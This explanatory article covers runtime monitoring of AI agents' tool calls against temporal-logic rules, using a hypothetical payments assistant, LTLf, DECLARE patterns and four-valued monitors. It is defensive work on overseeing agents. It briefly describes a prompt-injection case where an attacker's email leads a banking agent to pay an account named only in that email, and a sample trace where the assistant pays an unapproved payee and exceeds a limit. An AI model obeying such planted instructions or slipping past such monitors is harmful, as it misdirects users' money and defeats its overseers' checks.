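# Monitoring AI agents' tool calls against temporal safety rules on finite traces with data

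## What is an agent's action trace, and what rules can be checked against it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, edit a file, run a command or move money. Each session leaves an ordered record of the agent's actions. Researchers now check these records using runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks one run of a system against a precisely stated rule. The rules are temporal, meaning that they concern order and history. For instance, a rule may require an approval before a payment. The records are finite because every session ends, and they carry data, such as a payment's payee and amount.

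An agent's earlier actions matter because it can do harm through steps that each look harmless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes plans whose effects are individually plausible but catastrophic when combined.

### The loop and the record it leaves

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out its actions. The developer supplies a list of tools and the form of their arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a request that names it and gives the arguments. The surrounding application runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input for its next output. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software appends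 each call and its output to the prompt, queries the model again, and repeats until the model answers with a plain message. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

Ordinary code can inspect a tool call after the agent proposes it and before it runs. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that sits at this point, between agent and tools. A checking program placed there that can also block or replace a call is a gate, though blocking doesn't suit every rule. Developers don't always have access to this point. For example, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives notice of those calls only after they have run.

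An event is one recorded step of a session, which can be a tool call with its arguments, a tool's result, or a user action such as an approval. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for procedural rules, stores each call as a tuple (n, a, r, i) of the tool's name, arguments, result and position. The trace is the finite sequence of events in one session, and a prefix is the part of the trace up to some moment. A monitor is a program that reads such a sequence and gives a verdict on a rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) distinguishes online monitoring, which checks the prefix as it grows, from offline monitoring, which checks finished recordings.

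A gate must allow or block a call before the call's result exists, so a rule about results can only take effect afterwards. Monitors can also differ in what they count as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses two sequences. The first records everything that passes between the agent and its surroundings. In the second, only the agent's own actions count as steps, and each result is added to the record of the call that produced it. A message from the user therefore updates the stored context without adding a step, and "next" means the agent's next action. The example below, however, counts the user's approvals as events, which keeps the rules easier to read.

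A monitor has to keep its own record of the trace because the model's prompt may not preserve all of it. Bolin reports that when a conversation passes a size limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items.

### A payments assistant

Take an assistant that pays people on a user's behalf. It can send money and send receipts, and the user can approve a payee or revoke the assistant's access. Its operator wants four rules to hold:

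- R1: No money goes to a payee whom the user has not approved.
- R2: No payee receives more than 500 in a session.
- R3: After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing.
- R4: A receipt to the payee follows every payment.

One session of this assistant has six events. The table lists each event, along with the facts the rules depend on as they stand after that event.

| Event | Approved payees | Total to A | Total to B | Payments without a later receipt |
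|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 approve(A) | A | 0 | 0 | none |
| e2 send_money(A,200) | A | 200 | 0 | e2 |
| e3 send_receipt(A) | A | 200 | 0 | none |
| e4 send_money(A,250) | A | 450 | 0 | e4 |
| e5 send_money(B,40) | A | 450 | 40 | e4, e5 |
| e6 send_money(A,100) | A | 550 | 40 | e4, e5, e6 |

Event e5 breaks R1, because it pays B and the only approval in the trace is for A. Event e6 breaks R2, because it brings the total paid to A to 200 + 250 + 100 = 550. Neither call looks odd by itself. The 40 paid at e5 is the smallest payment of the session, and the 100 paid at e6 is less than either of the earlier payments to A, both of which were allowed. R3 holds so far because the user has not revoked anything. The receipt at e3 covers e2, but e4, e5 and e6 still lack one, so the assistant would have broken R4 if the session ended at e6. If the session continues, one receipt to A and one to B would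 satisfy R4, since it does not require a separate receipt for each payment.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules for agents by the information needed to reach a verdict. Action-local rules depend only on the current call. Relational rules compare its data with data from earlier events, as R1 does with the payee. Metric rules limit how long an earlier event counts, and R1 would become one if approvals expired after 24 hours. Content-semantic rules depend on the meaning of free text. A monitor of tool calls can check that a receipt went to A, but not whether the receipt's wording misleads A.

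The example includes an explicit user approval, e1. Kekatos and colleagues found none in 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. R1 presupposes that the user can reply during the session, but in AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve a payment it proposes.

### Four kinds of check

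A per-call filter applies a fixed test, such as an amount limit or a list of permitted tools, to the pending call alone. No amount limit can reproduce R2, because a limit low enough to stop the 100 at e6 would also stop the 200 at e2 and the 250 at e4, both of which R2 allows. Per-call filters can also fail when no sums are involved. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that can't be told apart by their final call. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account number that the lookup returned. In the other run, the inbox holds an attacker's instruction, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email.

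A developer can give a filter a memory, such as a running total for each payee, and some rule engines have one. The filter is then effectively a trace monitor written by hand for one application. Kekatos and colleagues object that such code is hard to audit and reuse, not that it cannot work.

A trace monitor needs the prefix and a formally stated rule, but not the model's weights or reasoning. In *AgentLTL*, the software appends the proposed call to the prefix and checks the extended sequence before the call runs, and the same sequence always gets the same verdict. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) reports a small trial on a demonstration system from Google, in which a weather agent hands over to a greeting agent and a farewell agent. One rule required that a greeting follow each handover to the greeting agent, and that control then return to the weather agent.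 With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs satisfied every rule. With a much smaller model in the greeting and farewell agents, some of ten further runs broke the rules, mostly through tool calls in the wrong order. The monitor checked actions, not the wording of replies, so the developer could keep the same rules when the model changed. Ten runs of a tutorial program are weak evidence about larger systems. A monitor's verdict also covers only one run, which *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, a textbook chapter, presents as a trade-off for a precise answer about that run.

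A language model can also act as judge. It takes the transcript and a rule in ordinary language, with no formula or fixed list of event types, and it can address the questions of meaning that a monitor cannot. But Xiao and colleagues call the verdicts of such judges stochastic and hard to reproduce, particularly on questions of safety. When Elkoussy and Perez used a judge to test one of their own trace checks, they ran it five times on every trace and averaged the answers. This makes a judge a poor choice for R2, which only requires addition, though it may be the only automatic way to check for a misleading receipt.

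Model checking takes place before deployment and needs the most information about the system. It requires a description of the system's possible states and steps, called a model (unrelated to language models). An algorithm uses this model to examine every possible execution, whereas a monitor decides only whether one sequence is permitted. Examining every execution is computationally harder. Leucker and Schallhart note that, for rules written as nondeterministic automata, checking one sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, while checking that all of a system's sequences are permitted is PSPACE-complete, a provably larger class of problems.

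Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, apply the idea to agents whose developers define the work as a graph, with nodes for model calls, tools and human review. Their program combines the graph with an automaton for the rule and searches all paths. Without running the agent, it can find a route to a sensitive tool that bypasses human review. In a test set of 18 workflows that they built themselves, 55% broke a rule requiring human review, which shows what the tool can detect rather than how often real products break such rules. Checking took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The proof does not cover what the language model writes, including the payee and the amount. The method is also of little use for the payments assistant. Its graph is a single loop in which any tool may follow any other, so the analysis would show only that a payment without approval is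 possible.

### Why nobody proves the model safe in advance

Verifying the language model itself, as engineers verify a program, would rule out bad sequences of tool calls at their source, but the model's opaque structure makes this difficult. A neural network is a fixed series of arithmetic instructions, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) treats it as open to formal proof in principle. But an engineer can't point to the line that compares a payee with the list of approved payees and prove something about it, as they could in a conventional payments program.

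The properties that researchers can prove about neural networks also differ in kind from R1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. A typical task in their competition consists of an image classifier, one picture of a handwritten digit, and a bound on how far the picture may change. The verifier must prove that the classification stays the same within that bound or produce a counterexample. R1 would have to hold for every conversation, email and result a tool might return, not just for inputs close to one example.

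Model size is another obstacle to formal verification. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit for formal verifiers at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which they run out of time or return bounds too loose to use. The limit is approximate, since the 2026 competition included VGG16, an image classifier with more than a hundred million parameters, but the language models behind agents commonly have billions.

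*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sound verifier that only tests a model's behaviour, without looking inside it, must in the worst case query the model on every text of up to n tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The number of such texts grows as the vocabulary size to the power n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 texts of exactly twenty tokens. The bound does not apply to methods that look inside the network, but those methods run into the size problem instead. Agents also usually draw the model's output at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt can lead to different calls, and the verifier has to prove a statement about probabilities.

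Proofs about whole agent workflows can avoid the difficulty by making assumptions about the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies that the steps of a workflow fit together, assuming that a model step that starts from the right conditions can deliver the right outcome. For R1, that would mean assuming what is in doubt.

Monitoring needs no such assumption about the model. In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart recommended it for black-box systems and for systems whose environment nobody can describe precisely. An agent that reads other people's email fits both descriptions. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) draws the same conclusion for language models, because outside observers can see little more than the models' outputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, agrees that static proof is currently impractical for whole systems that contain a language model, but presents monitoring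 as a complement to static proof, not a replacement. Both methods can use the same rules. Xavier and colleagues compile each temporal rule into one automaton, which their program runs over the workflow graph before deployment and over the stream of events afterwards.

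## How does temporal logic state a rule about a finite trace?

A monitor needs R1 to R4 written in a form that has one exact meaning on every trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL) does this by combining statements about single events with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs, including operating systems, which ideally never halt. A typical requirement for such systems is that every request is eventually followed by a response, and R4 has the same form.

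LTL formulas usually describe infinite traces, but an agent's session ends, as does a business process such as the handling of an insurance claim. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the events seen so far as the start of an unknown but finite trace. It uses LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but is defined over finite traces. The standard account of LTLf is *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013). Xiao and colleagues use the same logic for their rules about agents.

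### Operators and formulas

The smallest parts of a formula are atoms, which are true or false at each event. The payments assistant needs four: approve (the user approves a payee), revoke (the user revokes access), send (the call sends money) and receipt (the call sends a receipt). At e2, send is true and the others are false. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

The table gives the temporal operators. Here i is a position in a trace of n events, and φ and ψ are any formulas.

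| Operator | Name | True at position i if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | i < n, and φ is true at i + 1 |
| Xw φ | weak next | i = n, or φ is true at i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some position from i to n |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every position from i to n |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j from i to n, and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1 |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is true at i |

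A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. X and U are the only basic temporal operators. The others are abbreviations, with F φ standing for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and Xw φ for ¬X ¬φ. The present event counts as part of the future here, so F φ is true if φ is true now. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) instead defines "until" over strictly later events and marks the version that includes the present with a plus sign.

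Without payees and amounts, three of the four rules become:

- R1: (¬send) W approve
- R3: G(revoke → G ¬send)
- R4: G(send → F receipt)

R1 needs W, the weak form of "until", because U requires an approval to occur, so a session with no approvals and no payments would violate R1 even though it breaks no rule. In R3, the English phrase "sends nothing" is ambiguous, and the formula bans only sending money. If the ban also covered receipts, a user who revoked access straight after a payment would leave the assistant unable to satisfy both R3 and R4.

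R1 is true on the trace e1 to e4, whatever the assistant sends later. At position 1, approve is true and there are no earlier positions at which ¬send must hold, so the condition for "until" holds with j = 1. If the session had started with e2 instead, send would have been true at position 1 before any approval, and R1 would have been false even if the approval had come next.

R4 takes more work, because it has to hold for each payment separately.

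| Event | send | receipt | F receipt | send → F receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 approve(A) | false | false | true | true |
| e2 send_money(A,200) | true | false | true | true |
| e3 send_receipt(A) | false | true | true | true |
| e4 send_money(A,250) | true | false | false | false |

The column for F receipt is easiest to fill in from the bottom up, because F receipt is true at an event if receipt is true there or F receipt is true at the next event. The operator G requires "true" in every row of the last column, so e4 makes R4 false. The trace e1 to e3 satisfies R4, but e1 to e2 does not. Since the value can change with each new event, a monitor needs finer verdicts than true and false while a session is still running.

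### What changes when a trace ends

X and Xw mean the same on an infinite trace, where every event has a successor. They differ at the last event of a finite trace, where X φ is always false and Xw φ is always true. For example, an operator might require a receipt immediately after each payment. A session whose only payment is its last event violates G(send → X receipt) but satisfies G(send → Xw receipt).

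Some formulas lose their original meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, GF a means that a is true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that a is true at the last event. F a must hold at every position, including the last, and no events follow the last one, so a must be true there. Conversely, if a is true at the last event, F a holds at every position. An infinite trace that alternates between a and ¬a satisfies GF a ∧ GF ¬a, but no finite trace does, because a would have to be both true and false at the last event. FG a also means only that a is true at the last event. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly inside each other is pointless in LTLf. R4 avoids this problem because an implication separates its two operators.

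Rules that are each reasonable can also contradict each other on a finite trace. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, gives an example with two events, a and b, that never coincide. Every a needs a later b, every b needs a later a, and a occurs at least once. An infinite trace can satisfy these rules by alternating between a and b forever, but a finite trace cannot, because the last of these events has no later event to follow it as the rules require.

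Software can search for such contradictions before anyone uses the rules. The problem is PSPACE-complete in general, and known algorithms can take exponential time in the size of the formula. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-complete, which is believed to be easier, if trace length is bounded. Evaluating a formula on one recorded trace takes much less computation, since it only requires a table like the one above, with a column for each part of the formula.

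### Formulas about the past

A gate cannot use the bottom-up method because it must decide on a payment before later events occur, but the information it needs for R1 is in the past. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) defines past-time counterparts of the future operators. O φ ("once") is true at position i if φ is true at some position from 1 to i. H φ ("historically") is true at i if φ is true at every position from 1 to i. Y φ ("yesterday") is true at i if φ is true at the previous position. φ S ψ ("since") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j up to i and φ is true at every position after j up to i.

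G(send → O approve) is equivalent to the version of R1 with weak until. To evaluate it, the monitor can store one bit instead of the events themselves, because O approve is true at an event exactly when approve is true there or O approve was true at the previous event. The monitor starts the bit at 0, sets it to 1 at the first approval, and reads it whenever the assistant proposes a payment. On the example trace, the monitor sets the bit to 1 at e1, and it is still 1 at e2 and e4, so both payments pass.

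R3 becomes G(send → ¬O revoke) and needs its own bit. With "since", an operator can write a more lenient rule, G(send → (¬revoke S approve)), under which a new approval restores access after a revocation. This rule also needs one bit, which an approval sets to 1 and a revocation resets to 0.

Other rules can be translated in the same way as R1 and R3. Cimatti and colleagues recall a known result that formulas with only past operators, read at the last event of the trace, can express exactly the same properties as LTLf. R4, for example, becomes ¬(¬receipt S send), which means that by the end of the trace, every payment has been followed by a receipt. A single bit can track this too. Unlike R1, which must hold at every payment, R4 needs to hold only at the end of the session.

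De Giacomo and Vardi point out that no LTLf formula can express that a trace has an even number of events. They propose LDLf, which adds regular expressions, can express this property, and has the same worst-case complexity as LTLf. None of the four rules needs this extension.

### The DECLARE patterns

People who monitor business processes had such rules long before tool-calling agents existed. DECLARE, a widely used language in that field, offers rule templates with blanks for activity names. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners rarely write unrestricted LTLf formulas and commonly choose from these templates, which derive from a 1999 collection for verifying software and other systems. The following templates are the most relevant to the payments assistant.

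| Pattern | Formula | Use in the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | (¬b) W a | R1, with a = approve and b = send |
| Response | G(a → F b) | R4, with a = send and b = receipt |
| Negation succession | G(a → ¬F b) | R3, with a = revoke and b = send |
| Absence | G ¬a | No payments at all |
| At most once | ¬F(a ∧ X F a) | No more than one payment in a session |
| Alternate response | G(a → X(¬a U b)) | A receipt before the next payment |
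| Chain response | G(a → X b) | A receipt immediately after each payment |

The response patterns differ in strictness. Chiariello and colleagues note that chain response implies alternate response, which implies plain response. The payment at e2 meets all three, since the receipt follows at e3. The payment at e4 violates chain and alternate response, because the next event, e5, is another payment. Later events cannot undo these violations, though later receipts could still satisfy R4. An operator who wants to keep missing receipts from accumulating could therefore choose a stricter pattern.

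Even specialists have made mistakes about the end of the trace when defining these patterns. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali found that one pattern, meant only to stop b from coming directly after a, also stopped a from being the last event, because its formula used strong next. No paper on DECLARE had mentioned this side effect. Chiariello and colleagues later changed strong next to weak next in a different pattern, alternate precedence. For the payments assistant, alternate precedence would require a fresh approval for each payment, and the version with strong next would also have forbidden any session from ending with a payment.

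R2 matches none of these templates because they can limit how often something happens but cannot add up amounts. Xiao and colleagues handle such rules by keeping counters outside the formula. At each event, their software updates the counters and compares them with the limit, and the result enters the formula as an ordinary atom. R2 can then be written as G ¬over_limit, where over_limit is true when a payment takes its payee's total above 500.

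### Safety properties and response obligations

A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Equivalently, if a trace satisfies a safety property, so do all its prefixes. R1 is a safety property because a later approval cannot undo a payment made without one. R2 and R3 are too, because nothing the assistant does later can undo an excessive payment or a payment made after revocation.

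R4 fails the test because the trace e1 to e3 satisfies it, but the prefix e1 to e2, which lacks the receipt, does not. R4 is a response obligation, a rule that one event must eventually follow another. Xiao and colleagues observe that no finite prefix can refute such a rule while the session may still continue, so their monitor checks it again when the session ends.

On infinite traces, as Cimatti and colleagues recall, an LTL formula expresses a safety property exactly when it is equivalent to G α for some formula α that uses only past operators. The same form works on finite traces if a past-time equivalent of the rule is required to hold at every event. This doesn't change the meaning of R1, R2 or R3, but it would make R4 forbid every payment, since no receipt can exist at the moment of paying.

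The choice between strong and weak next can determine whether a rule is a safety property. A session that stops right after a payment violates G(send → X receipt), but adding a receipt would repair the violation, so the rule is not a safety property on finite traces. With Xw, a session violates the rule only if something other than a receipt directly follows a payment, and no later event can repair that. Cimatti and colleagues prove more generally that, on finite traces, the formulas built from weak next and "release" (a relative of weak until), with negation only on atoms, express exactly the safety properties of LTLf.

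### One approval for every payee

The payment to B at e5 breaks R1 as the operator meant it, but the formula (¬send) W approve is still true on e1 to e5, because e1 contains an approval and the atom approve does not record which payee was approved. The past-time version fails in the same way. The approval of A has already set the bit to 1, so the gate allows the payment to B. After one approval, the formula permits payments to anyone for the rest of the session. R4 has a similar gap, since a single receipt to A after e5 would also count as the missing receipt to B.

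The operator could define separate atoms for each payee, such as approve_A and send_A, and write one copy of R1 for A and another for B. That works if the list of payees is fixed in advance, but an invoice that arrives during the session can name a payee for whom no copy exists. A general rule has to quantify over payees.

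## What can a monitor say before the session has ended?

R4 is false on the trace e1 to e2 and true on e1 to e3. A monitor that reported only these truth values would announce a violation after every payment and withdraw it once the receipt followed. An operator also needs to know whether a verdict can still change. This problem arises even when R1, R3 and R4 are stated without payees and amounts.

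### Three verdicts and four

Early LTL monitors took either a weak or a strong view of a prefix. On the weak view, a formula counted as true if nothing had gone wrong yet. On the strong view, it counted as true only if the prefix had already made it so. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart argue in *Monitoring of real-time properties* that each view misleads for some rules. For example, on the weak view, a ban on all payments, G ¬send, is true until the first payment, although the next event may break it. The formula (¬send) U approve is also true once the user has approved a payee before any payment, but no later event can change that. A verdict of "true" therefore doesn't show whether the rule can still be broken.

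Their remedy is a third value. For a prefix u and a formula φ, where uσ stands for u followed by σ, the verdict is

- true, if φ holds on uσ for every infinite continuation σ;
- false, if φ holds on uσ for no infinite continuation σ;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

The first two verdicts are final, so a monitor can stop when it reaches one. The definition also requires the monitor to report a final verdict at the first prefix whose continuations either all satisfy the rule or all violate it. Researchers call such a monitor anticipatory.

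*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) points out that "inconclusive" is the absence of a truth value rather than a third one, so the verdicts on the parts of a formula do not determine the verdict on the whole. Before a session begins, F approve and F ¬approve are each inconclusive, but F approve ∨ F ¬approve is already true, because the first event either is an approval or isn't. F approve ∨ F receipt also joins two inconclusive parts, but is itself inconclusive.

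For R4, "inconclusive" covers both the moment after e2, when a receipt is missing, and the moment after e3, when none is. A four-valued monitor separates the two by also evaluating the formula as if the trace ended now. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use these definitions:

| Verdict | φ on the trace so far | φ on the finite continuations |
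|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | true | true on all of them |
| Currently satisfied | true | false on at least one |
| Currently violated | false | true on at least one |
| Permanently violated | false | false on all of them |

Exactly one of the four verdicts applies to any trace. Xiao and colleagues' gate rejects a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. If it also rejected calls that leave a rule currently violated, it would reject every payment because of R4.

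### Infinite or finite continuations

The three-valued definition quantifies over infinite continuations, because Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart treat the observed trace as the start of an execution that never stops. LTLf monitors quantify over finite continuations instead, which changes the verdict for some formulas.

After any prefix, an infinite execution could still satisfy GF a ∧ GF ¬a by alternating between a and ¬a forever, or violate it by repeating a forever. A three-valued monitor for infinite traces therefore reports "inconclusive" after every event. No finite trace satisfies the formula, so an LTLf monitor reports a permanent violation at the first event. An operator who wrote such a rule for finite sessions but ran it on a tool for infinite traces would never learn of the mistake.

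With GF a alone, the infinite-trace monitor is again inconclusive forever. The LTLf monitor switches between currently satisfied and currently violated, depending on whether a is true at the latest event.

Amjad and colleagues recommend keeping infinite traces for monitoring because they think the system's behaviour continues after observation stops. This suits a server that is meant to run indefinitely, and perhaps an agent deployed in the same way. De Giacomo and colleagues use finite traces for business processes, which end, as a session of the payments assistant does. The choice doesn't change any final verdict for R1, R3 or R4. But finite traces give the two "current" verdicts a plain meaning, since they are what the operator would record if the session stopped at that point.

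### From a formula to an automaton

A monitor cannot try out the continuations one by one, because there are infinitely many. The usual solution is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads one event at a time and always has exactly one next state. For an LTLf formula, the construction has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a DFA that accepts exactly the finite traces on which the formula is true. Its input at each event is the set of atoms that are true there.
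2. For each state, compute which states the automaton can reach from it.
3. Label the states. An accepting state gets "permanently satisfied" if it can reach only accepting states, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. A rejecting state gets "permanently violated" if it can reach only rejecting states, and "currently violated" otherwise.

During the session, the monitor follows one transition per event and reports the label of the state it reaches. The label is correct because every continuation of the trace follows a path from that state. Some continuation reverses the current value exactly when one of these paths ends in a state of the opposite kind.

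The automaton for R1, (¬send) W approve, has three states. It starts in a waiting state and stays there until the first approval or payment. An approval moves it to an approved state, and a payment moves it to a broken state. It can't leave either of these, so the approved state, which is accepting, is labelled "permanently satisfied", and the broken state, which is rejecting, is labelled "permanently violated". The waiting state is accepting because a session without payments obeys R1, but it can still reach the broken state, so it is labelled "currently satisfied".

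In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) derive a monitor of the same shape for a C++ program in which no thread may start before initialisation has finished. They write the rule with strong "until", as ¬spawn U init. Using weak "until" (W) instead would not change their three-valued monitor, because the correct verdict in the waiting state is "inconclusive" with either operator. In a four-valued monitor, the waiting state's label would change from "currently violated" to "currently satisfied".

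R3 also needs three states: access not revoked, access revoked, and payment made after revocation. R4 needs two: receipt outstanding and no receipt outstanding. The monitors output the following on the first four events of the example.

| After event | R1 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 approve(A) | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| e2 send_money(A,200) | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
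| e3 send_receipt(A) | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| e4 send_money(A,250) | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |

A three-valued monitor would report "true" for R1 and "inconclusive" for R3 and R4 in every row. R3 cannot be permanently satisfied while the session runs, because the user could still revoke access and the assistant could then pay someone.

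The verdict on R1 is final at e1, so the monitor could stop checking the rule there. But a final verdict applies only to the formula as written, and the payment to B at e5 breaks the rule the operator had in mind.

The construction takes more steps for infinite traces. Bauer and colleagues build one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. Both are Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. A prefix gets the verdict "false" if every state the first automaton can reach by reading it is one from which no infinite trace is accepted. It gets "true" if the same holds for the second automaton. They then make both automata deterministic and combine them into one machine with three outputs.

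Either route can produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Common rules produce much smaller ones. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in the journal version of *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from the 1999 collection behind the DECLARE templates. Almost every monitor had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. But an operator may want one monitor for a conjunction of many rules, and Winkler and colleagues report that constructing the automaton becomes a bottleneck when the conjunction is large.

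### Rewriting the formula after each event

With formula progression, the monitor rewrites the formula after each event into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy, so it doesn't have to build the automaton in advance. In the table, φ′ is φ rewritten for the current event.

| Formula | Rewritten, if more events follow | Rewritten, if this event is the last |
|---|---|---|
| an atom | true or false, as observed | true or false, as observed |
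| X φ | φ | false |
| Xw φ | φ | true |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ | φ′ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ | φ′ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | ψ′ |

R4 is G(send → F receipt). The approval at e1 leaves it unchanged. The payment at e2 turns it into F receipt ∧ R4, meaning a receipt is due and the rule still applies. The receipt at e3 makes F receipt true, so only R4 remains. The payment at e4 brings back F receipt ∧ R4.

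The method of Winkler and colleagues gets a four-valued verdict by rewriting the formula twice at each event, once with each column of the table. The last column gives the value if the trace ended now. At e4 this is false, because e4 is a payment and no receipt follows. The monitor then checks whether any trace satisfies the formula in the middle column, F receipt ∧ R4. A trace with a single receipt does, so R4 is currently violated but not permanently violated. If the value had been true, the monitor would have checked whether any continuation could make the remaining formula false.

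The second check is a satisfiability problem, which can take exponential time. Xiao and colleagues use a faster monitor that skips this check and reports a permanent violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to the constant "false". This is sound because the remaining formula is true on the rest of the trace exactly when the original formula is true on the whole trace, so if the remaining formula is "false", no continuation can satisfy the original. However, the monitor may report a violation some time after it has become permanent.

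Suppose the operator had chosen a stricter R3, under which a revocation bans receipts as well as payments, and the user revokes access straight after e2. R4 still requires F receipt, while R3 now requires G ¬receipt. Nothing can satisfy F receipt ∧ G ¬receipt, so the two rules together are permanently violated at the moment of revocation. But an event without a receipt turns the formula into (false ∨ F receipt) ∧ (true ∧ G ¬receipt), which simplifies back to the same formula. Only a receipt would turn it into "false". The monitor that needs less computation would therefore report the violation only when the assistant sent the forbidden receipt. If the assistant never sent one, the monitor would report nothing before the session ended.

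The delay also depends on the rule's syntax. A monitor that reports a violation only when the rule rewrites to the constant "false" catches every violation of G ¬send immediately. Yet it may never report a violation of the equivalent rule G(¬send ∨ F false), because F false rewrites to itself. Bauer and colleagues give such formulas as a reason to base monitors on all possible continuations rather than on the rule's syntax. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression finds every final verdict only if the formula simplifier is powerful enough.

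Separate monitors for each rule would miss the conflict in the example even if each one were exact. After the revocation, R4 alone is only currently violated, and the stricter R3 alone is currently satisfied. De Giacomo and colleagues describe the same problem in a ticket-booking process where a customer who pays must eventually get the ticket, and a cancelled booking can never lead to a ticket. After a payment and a cancellation, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation satisfies both. They therefore run one monitor per rule and another for all the rules together. Xiao and colleagues check their rules for contradictions before use, but R4 and the stricter R3 would pass that check because a session without a revocation can satisfy both.

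Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on formulas without arithmetic. Progression with the satisfiability check handled 18% more test cases than the automaton method, which ran out of time on large formulas. Where both succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more cases than the automaton alone. Either method would work for the payments assistant's short rules, but the automaton has the advantage of doing all the heavy computation before the session starts.

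### Rules that no prefix can settle

For some rules, a session can reach a point after which no final verdict is possible. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if neither it nor any finite extension receives the verdict "true" or "false". A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a final verdict always remains possible. All safety properties are monitorable. So are rules such as F receipt, which is satisfied at the first receipt, and some rules of neither kind.

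R4 is not monitorable. To prove it, take any prefix u whatsoever.

- Add a receipt to u, and after it only events that are neither payments nor receipts. Every payment in u now has a later receipt, so R4 is true. The verdict on u cannot be "false".
- Add a payment to u instead, and after it only events that are neither payments nor receipts. This payment never gets a receipt, so R4 is false. The verdict on u cannot be "true".

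The argument holds for both finite and infinite continuations. Since u was arbitrary, no prefix settles R4. The two-state automaton gives the same result. Each state can reach the other, so neither can carry a permanent label.

Rules whose monitor can only ever output "inconclusive" are common. Bauer and colleagues tested a collection of 97 formulas drawn from real specifications, and 43 of them produced such a monitor, with a single state.

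Winkler and colleagues nevertheless write that every LTLf formula is monitorable. This is true in a weaker sense of "monitorable", because a four-valued monitor can always report something useful, such as that a receipt is outstanding. For R4, though, the report will never be final while the session can continue.

### Who decides that a session is over?

When the session ends, any open verdict on the finite trace becomes final, so "currently satisfied" becomes "satisfied" and "currently violated" becomes "violated". For safety properties, this final check finds no new violations. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if the surroundings behaved as the rule requires, a finished trace violates a safety property exactly when some prefix had already violated it permanently. For R4, however, only the check at the end can find a violation.

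The monitor therefore needs a signal that the session has ended, and the trace does not contain one. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the loop stops when the model answers with a plain message, but that only ends the agent's turn. The user may reply a minute later or the next morning, and the assistant can then send the missing receipt. Somebody has to decide whether the end of a turn, a closed window or a day without activity counts as the end of the session.

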